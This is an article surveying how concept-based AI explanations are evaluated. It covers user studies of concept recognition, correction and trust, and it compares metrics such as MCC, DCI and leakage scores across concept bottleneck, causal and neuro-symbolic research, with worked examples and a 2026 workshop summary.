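In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested this with 125 people recruited online. Participants looked at a photograph and ticked the concepts they could see in it. An interface used their ticks to compute scores for four possible scenes, such as "bedroom", and participants then guessed which scene the model had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts.

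| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Correct prediction of the model | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | not asked | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

For the concept groups, Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated each prediction from the concepts participants ticked, taking the scene with the highest score. They had chosen photographs for which correct ticks always give the model's answer. The errors of about 36% therefore come entirely from failures to recognise concepts, and the test shows little about whether people understood how the model combines them. The advantage over example images is also uncertain, because the largest gap, 4.8 points, has a standard error of about 7 if the groups were equal in size.

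In a separate question, participants chose between explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, knowing that longer ones matched the model more often. 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use at most 32. This limit is based on preference, since nobody tried the recognition task with 64 concepts, and recognition was already worse with 16 than with 8. Still, the usual bird model has 112 concepts, far more than most participants wanted.

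Short explanations can mislead too. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier with two sets of annotated photographs. For "hockey arena", the explanation from one set listed the concepts "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard", while the explanation from the other listed "plaything" and "road". A reader would form very different ideas of the model depending on which set the analyst used.

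### Do concepts help people decide?

Someone who can't predict a model's output may still make better decisions with its help. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested this with 705 participants in two studies. One group judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure", and the other distinguished two species of sparrow, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each model had only six concepts. Every participant received one of four kinds of support and judged ten items, eight of which the model classified correctly.

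| Support | Accuracy, emails | Accuracy, sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

In both studies, people who saw concepts did significantly better than people without support. But they did not do significantly better than people who saw only the model's answer, so most of the gain may come from the answer. Some evidence suggests that concepts help people notice the model's mistakes. When the model misclassified an email, participants who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer.

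About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did. Without them, accuracy on the sparrows was 86%, just significantly above the 79% for the group that saw only the answer (p = 0.049). This comparison favours the interactive group, because excluding inactive people leaves the more motivated ones, while the other group kept its unmotivated members. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference for emails, but careful inspection may help more with birds. They also checked by hand that every concept was visible in the bird photographs, which avoids the annotation errors described earlier.

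Participants mostly changed the concepts that the model had detected wrongly. In the bird study, they changed 33% of wrongly detected concepts and 5% of correctly detected ones. For emails, where the concepts are more subjective, the figures were 22% and 9%.

Correcting a model's concepts doesn't always improve its answers. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) studied 12 dermatology clinicians who diagnosed skin conditions and 104 lay people who played Blackjack. In most settings, participants' changes made the concepts more accurate, but only a deliberately weakened Blackjack model gave better answers as a result. Only 14 of the clinicians' 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis. People may understand each concept but not how much weight the model gives it.

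Many changes weren't meant as corrections. Furby and colleagues classified 45 of the clinicians' changes and 160 of the players' 243 as adjustments, in which people tried intermediate values or changed the same concept repeatedly, apparently to see how the model would react. Intervention curves are computed by replacing predictions with true values, so they do not capture this use.

Players also agreed with the model on 86.7% of moves when they had changed a concept and on 77.1% when they had not. Furby and colleagues see signs of excessive trust, because accuracy did not improve significantly. But the 86.7% includes agreement with either the model's original suggestion or a later one, so players had more chances to agree. Agreement with the original suggestion alone was 76.7%.

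### When the person is unsure

Suppose the car's encoder gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2, and a passenger says there is "probably" a red light. The probability of stopping is 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68 if the software translates "probably" as 0.6, and 0.92 if it uses 0.9.

In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) found that this choice can strongly affect accuracy on bird photographs. Annotators had marked their answers about the photographs as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". It also matters which options the doubt covers. An annotator may hesitate between a dagger-like and a pointed beak but be certain that it isn't rounded. Corrections became much less useful when the researchers spread the doubt over all beak shapes.

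Collins and colleagues asked 89 people directly for the probabilities that birds had particular attributes. Each person described two birds using 28 groups of attributes, which produced 4,984 answers. Most people were reasonably well calibrated, partly because they correctly gave 0% to rare colours such as purple. But on average they set small probabilities too low and large ones too high, often rounding them to 0% or 100%.

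Concept embedding models handled these answers poorly. Some human corrections changed a wrong species prediction to the right one, but others changed a right prediction to a wrong one, even when an algorithm that knew the true answer chose which concept to correct. Training on uncertain concept labels helped, but in simulations too much uncertainty in training made corrections less effective. The photographs were harder than usual, because about half were ones the models had misclassified in every training run.

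### Ratings and plausibility

Asking people whether they like an explanation is easier than testing what they learned from it. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), volunteers judged whether the concepts were visible, described the image faithfully, and had a clear causal relationship to the prediction. The volunteers couldn't see what had caused the prediction, so they could only judge whether the explanation sounded reasonable. "Yellow crown" would get a good rating for a bird with a yellow crown even if the network had recognised the bird from its background. The study also used only images that the models had classified correctly, so it could not show whether the concepts help people detect errors.

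People can rate explanations highly even when they haven't seen any. Blackjack players who saw only the accurate model's suggestions gave its explanations an average score of 0.74 out of 1, similar to the scores from several groups who saw concepts. Ratings can also move in the opposite direction to performance. In the sparrow study, participants who changed concepts were more accurate than those who saw only the answer, but they agreed less strongly that the system outperforms a novice, possibly because they noticed more of its mistakes.

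Automated judges can inherit these problems. *CBX-Bench* (2026) scores CBM explanations with a council of multimodal language models and validates the scores against human preferences. If people prefer plausible explanations to faithful ones, this validation will not correct the same bias in the scores.

### Would experts do better?

Most participants in these studies were lay people, who may struggle with concepts that a specialist would recognise. Evidence from specialists is scarce. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found six studies of concept-based explanations with clinicians. In the largest, 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged the explanations useful in 75% of cases. In another, five gastroenterologists preferred concept-based explanations to gradient-based ones.

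The review also compares studies of prostate scans. Seven radiologists who used interactive concepts reported better understanding and trust, and they scored the scans more accurately. In two other studies, each with ten radiologists, explanations that highlighted parts of the image did not help. The review attributes the difference largely to the type of explanation, but the studies also differed in design, and only the concept-based system is described as interactive. Testing fixed concepts, interactive concepts and highlighted regions with the same radiologists and scans would separate the effect of explanation type from that of interactivity.

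## Why are results hard to compare across the traditions?

Each tradition's tests give a different result for the encoder that swaps its two concepts. In this example, "red light" and "pedestrian" are independent, and each is present with probability 1/2. The car stops if either is present. Each unit outputs 1 when the other unit's concept is present and 0 when it is absent.

| Test | Swapped encoder | Perfect encoder |
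|---|---|---|
| Answer accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Concept accuracy | 50% | 100% |
| Mean correlation coefficient (MCC) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Excess information about stopping, per unit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Excess information about the other concept, per unit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Answer accuracy after correcting only "red light" | 75% | 100% |
| Answer accuracy after correcting both concepts | 100% | 100% |

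Concept accuracy is 50% because the units match the concepts they are named after only when the street has both a red light and a pedestrian, or neither. MCC is 1.0 because it pairs each unit with the factor it follows, regardless of the unit's name. Each unit carries 0.311 bits about stopping, the same as the concept it is named after, so it has no excess information about stopping. But each unit also carries a full bit about the other concept, whereas the true value of its own concept carries no information about the other. If someone corrects only the "red light" unit, the car drives on whenever there is a pedestrian but no red light.

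This encoder gets the same answer accuracy, MCC and accuracy after full correction as a perfect one, so a paper that reported only those metrics would not show the difference. The two impurity scores from *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* give opposite results for it. Its OIS is 1, the worst value, while its NIS is about 0.5, the best, because the NIS is computed by first finding the units that correlate with each label, regardless of the units' names.

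Most of the disagreement here depends on whether the evaluator may rename the units before scoring them. If the evaluator knows that the units are either named correctly or swapped, one labelled photograph with a red light and no pedestrian is enough to tell which. After renaming, the encoder gets a perfect score in every row. Other obstacles to comparing results are harder to remove than this one.

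### The same word for different tests

"Completeness" has several meanings. In DCI, completeness is high when each factor needs only one unit. In *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024), it means that the concepts suffice to explain a network, and elsewhere it means that they suffice to determine the true answer. Suppose a model has four units and spreads each of the car's two concepts evenly over two of them. Its DCI completeness is 1 − log 2/log 4 = 0.5, although the units determine the answer. If another model has a clean "red light" unit but does not represent pedestrians, its DCI completeness for red lights is 1, although it lacks half a bit of information about whether to stop.

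"Fidelity" is just as ambiguous. The survey uses it for completeness and soundness together, Espinosa Zarlenga uses it for agreement with concept labels, and Kůr and colleagues use it for how well the concepts reproduce the network's output. If a car stops at red shop signs because its "red light" unit responds to them, the unit's fidelity is poor in Espinosa Zarlenga's sense but can be perfect in Kůr and colleagues' sense.

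The term "intervention" causes more trouble because different kinds of intervention test different things. Skirzyński and colleagues let the user either overwrite a concept's value inside the model or edit the input, for example by digitally enhancing faint dots in a skin image until the model detects them. In causal representation learning, an intervention changes a cause in the world.

Suppose a perfect encoder with one unit for "red light" and one for "pedestrians" is given a photograph of an empty street. Overwriting the "red light" unit changes only that unit and tests only the label predictor. Painting a red light into the photograph also tests the encoder. Turning the real traffic light red lets pedestrians cross, so both units may change.

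The phrase "without interventions" in the full title of *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* means that the method needs no experiments on the process that generates the data. Someone who knows only concept bottleneck models (CBMs) might think it means that nobody corrects the model's concepts.

### Who decides what is true?

If a branch hides a bird's legs in a photograph, an annotator may mark the leg colour as "not visible". A dataset that labels whole species would still give the species' usual leg colour, and a simulator would give the exact colour of the hidden legs. An encoder that outputs 0.5 for "black legs" is reasonable by the annotator's label but inaccurate by the other two.

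Skirzyński and colleagues found missing concept values in five of the ten datasets that CBM papers use most. They also found that correcting a concept had no clear practical purpose in five of the ten. The bird dataset has both problems, yet 72 of the 123 papers they reviewed use it. Simulated data have no missing values, but a simulator's list of factors may not include the concepts people would choose.

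The traditions also differ in supervision. Comparing a CBM, a neuro-symbolic model and a causal encoder by concept accuracy favors the CBM, because it is the only one trained on concept labels. MCC removes the need for matching names, but it doesn't remove the advantage the CBM gained from those labels.

Practice varies even within a tradition. Knab and colleagues surveyed two CBM papers from 2020 and 50 from 2025, and they describe the methods as fragmented. Joshi and colleagues found that 61% of papers on nonlinear independent component analysis used MCC, compared with 29% of those on causal representation learning, although both fields study how to recover hidden factors.

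### Yes-or-no concepts and continuous factors

Suppose the temperature is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 40 °C, and one unit outputs it exactly. In causal representation learning, this unit has recovered its factor perfectly. In a CBM, however, the labelled concept might be "hot", meaning above 20 °C. The unit's AUC for "hot" is 1, but its correlation with the label is only 0.87. A unit that outputs a perfect yes or no for "hot" matches the label exactly, but its correlation with the temperature is also 0.87. Switching to Spearman correlation doesn't remove the mismatch, because it is 0.87 in both cases too.

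The exact temperature also counts as leakage. Suppose a second concept is "risk of frost", meaning below 5 °C. Knowing the temperature removes all 0.54 bits of uncertainty about this concept, while knowing only whether it is hot removes 0.14 bits. The difference, 0.41 bits after rounding, is the unit's interconcept leakage, even though the unit contains only its own factor.

Joshi and colleagues' analysis of recovery metrics doesn't cover discrete factors, so its recommendations may not apply to the yes-or-no concepts in most CBMs.

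A concept may also occupy several units. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, an encoder stores a voltage V as two numbers, a₁ and a₂, with V = √(a₁² + a₂²). If the direction of the vector (a₁, a₂) is random, neither number correlates with the voltage. The voltage then adds nothing to MCC, and a linear probe predicts it with an R² of 0, but a suitable nonlinear probe reaches an R² of 1. Concept embedding models also store each concept as a vector, so a low MCC may reflect how they store concepts rather than what they have learned.

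### Datasets made for one kind of test

The bird photographs have attribute labels and species names, but nobody can generate a second set in which wing colour and tail colour vary independently. They also lack logical rules for deriving species from attributes, which rsbench's tool needs to count shortcuts. Temporal Causal3DIdent, a dataset of computer-drawn objects, has known true positions, rotations and colours, but *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* uses it without a final answer to predict, which is needed for both intervention curves and measures of task leakage.

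Embeddings from real pretrained models usually have no ground-truth concepts. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) therefore adapts tests from *SAEBench* as a proxy for the quality of the extracted concepts. To compare two models, it separately measures how well one model's representation translates into the other's and how consistent their concepts are. This allows comparison without labels, but any weaknesses in the *SAEBench* tests carry over.

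A researcher can avoid some of these gaps by adding to a synthetic dataset, for example by writing a rule that produces an answer for each image from its objects' colours and positions. The same images would then support recovery scores, shortcut counts and intervention curves.

### Naming causal variables with a few labels

*Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* connects two traditions by giving human names to the variables that a causal method has learned. To find out which variable matches which concept, it fits a regression for each concept on all the units, minimising

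(1/n) × sum of squared errors + λ√p × Σⱼ ‖βⱼ‖,

where n is the number of labelled examples and βⱼ contains the p coefficients for unit j. The penalty, called the group lasso, tends to set all the coefficients of an unhelpful unit to zero together. The algorithm then chooses the one-to-one pairing with the largest total ‖βⱼ‖, much as MCC does with correlations. For the swapped encoder, the regression for "red light" would give a large coefficient to the unit named "pedestrian" and almost none to the other, so the algorithm would exchange the names.

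The paper proves that the number of labelled examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables. With one coefficient per unit and a 95% chance of matching every concept correctly, its formula gives only 1.8 times as many examples for 1,000 variables as for ten. But the guarantee holds only when correlations between units are below about 0.07, which rules out many real datasets. The formula is also conservative, giving about 2,500 examples for ten variables with correlations of at most 0.036 and noise a tenth as large as the signal.

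The experiments often needed far fewer. The table shows the share of variables matched to the wrong concept when the regression was linear. DMS-VAE, iVAE and CITRIS-VAE are causal encoders, and Action Sparsity is a synthetic time series with ten causal variables.

| Encoder and dataset | 10 labelled examples | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | R² with 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMS-VAE, Action Sparsity | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
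| iVAE, Action Sparsity | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CITRIS-VAE, Temporal Causal3DIdent | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| iVAE, Temporal Causal3DIdent | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 |

The first two rows use the same data, so the large difference between them comes from the encoders. The last column shows that correct names don't guarantee accurate values. With 1,000 examples, every CITRIS-VAE variable had the right name, but the regressions explained only 43% of the variance in the concepts. A neural network explained 59% and needed fewer examples to find the names, but took about 100 times as much computing time.

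In these image and time-series tests, the "concepts" were the simulators' own factors. The results therefore show that a few labels can solve the naming problem when concepts correspond to causal variables, but not how often the concepts people use correspond to them.

### One score for different kinds of model

*Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* scored models from different families on the same synthetic datasets. Every factor in these datasets is known and has a yes-or-no concept label, and the amount of dependence between concepts can be adjusted. The models included CBMs, concept whitening (which aligns a layer's activations with labelled concepts), networks that discover concepts while learning a task, and autoencoders designed for disentanglement.

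CBMs had the lowest OIS, as expected for models trained on concept labels. But concept whitening also used labels, and its OIS was at least as high as that of methods that didn't. Neither tradition's usual tests could have shown this, because papers on concept models rarely measured purity and papers on disentanglement rarely included supervised concept models.

A less certain result is that unsupervised autoencoders sometimes had a better OIS than weakly supervised ones. The weakly supervised autoencoders were also worse at predicting the concepts, and the OIS counts missing information as impurity, so they may have lost information about the concepts rather than mixed them.

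A shared theory may also help. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires, 2026) reduces identifiability proofs for many extraction methods to the single problem of describing the intersection of two sets. This makes it easier to compare what these methods can recover in principle, but an evaluator still has to test what a trained model has recovered.

### The ICLR 2026 workshop

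Researchers from the three traditions met at the Unifying Concept Representation Learning (UCRL) workshop in Rio de Janeiro in April 2026. According to ICLR's description of the event, attempts to adapt ideas between the fields are "limited at best" and the question of how to learn and evaluate concepts is "largely unanswered". The organisers include Sara Magliacane, who co-wrote the paper on naming causal variables, Stefano Teso, who helped develop the account of the person as a second observer, and Efthymia Tsamoura, who helped prove when answers alone are enough to learn the concepts.

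The UCRL workshop's *Call for Papers* asked for metrics that assess learned concepts, with a focus on how people will use them. Its *Workshop Schedule* lists five contributed talks, and none of their titles mentions comparing metrics across the traditions. One of these talks, Marco Fumero's work on errors in sparse autoencoders, is directly relevant to evaluation. The others covered topics such as the concept space of language models and the automatic interpretation of visual concepts. The six invited talks included *In Defense of Concept Leakage* by Espinosa Zarlenga (2026).

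The workshop limited papers to six pages and did not publish formal proceedings. This format suits early ideas better than an agreed standard, which would need tests on many models and datasets.

### Would a single score help?

People use concepts for different purposes, which is one reason to reject a common score. The swapped encoder is harmless to a passenger who only wants the car to stop, but dangerous to one who corrects its concepts. Averaging its concept accuracy of 0.5 and its MCC of 1.0 gives 0.75, which neither passenger can use to judge whether the encoder is safe for them.

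Skirzyński and colleagues use separate scores even for different uses of the same CBM. For decision support, they measure the gain, which is the model's accuracy after corrections minus the accuracy of an ordinary model. For automation, they measure

work saved = share of cases the model handles − average share of concepts that people check,

while requiring a fixed accuracy on the cases it handles.

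Accuracy after corrections and the amount of work saved can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose an ordinary model is 88% accurate. After corrections, model A is 92% accurate, four points better, and model B is 87% accurate, one point worse. But A's confidence is a poor guide to when it is right, so it can handle only 20% of cases at the required accuracy, compared with 60% for B. If people check 10% of the concepts for either model, the work saved falls to 10% for A and 50% for B.

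Raman and colleagues test whether a concept score depends on the right part of the image. They likewise call these tests complementary to OIS and NIS, since each measures a different desirable property.

One argument for a shared measure is that without it, researchers can choose the test on which their method does best, and surprising results such as the impurity of concept whitening go unnoticed. This is a good reason to run the same tests on every model, but it doesn't require combining the results into one number.

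*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) shows the benefit of keeping scores separate. One table lists concept accuracy, the concepts' effect and DCI side by side. The paper adds a placebo concept to a model and compares versions with and without alignment.

| Version with a placebo concept | Accuracy, two concepts | DCI disentanglement | Concept effect, all active |
|---|---|---|---|
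| With alignment | 95.6% and 99.3% | 0.999 | 67.0% |
| Without alignment | 95.7% and 99.4% | 0.999 | 0.9% |

The accuracy scores are almost identical, and so are the disentanglement scores, so a paper that reported only these two measures would not have shown the large difference in the last column. Averaging all the scores would have made that difference look smaller.

### What papers would have to report

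Joshi and colleagues provide a checklist for recovery metrics, which includes the noise baseline and the correlations between factors discussed earlier. A reader from another tradition would also need to know:

- what each concept means, which values it can take, who or what supplied the true values, and how many are missing
- which concept labels, answers, rules or other information the model had in training
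- which units represent each concept, and whether the label predictor receives those units or something else
- whether the evaluator renamed or rescaled units before scoring, how many labels this took, and what the scores were before and after
- what "intervention" means in the paper, and how accuracy changes after each correction, not only after the last

The fourth item would show that the swapped encoder has a concept accuracy of 50% before renaming and 100% after. A neuro-symbolic researcher could use the first number, and a causal researcher could use the second.

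Researchers could allow many more comparisons by publishing the model's outputs for every test image, with the true concept values and answers. For 10,000 images and 112 concepts with one unit each, the data would be about 2.3 million numbers, or a few megabytes. Others could then compute concept accuracy, confusion matrices, MCC, R², DCI and most leakage scores without retraining the model. To repeat the corrections, they would also need the label predictor, which is often small.

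Some tests require the concept encoder itself. Without it, nobody can check whether the "red light" concept responds to the right part of a photo, or whether it activates when someone adds a red light to a photo of an empty street.
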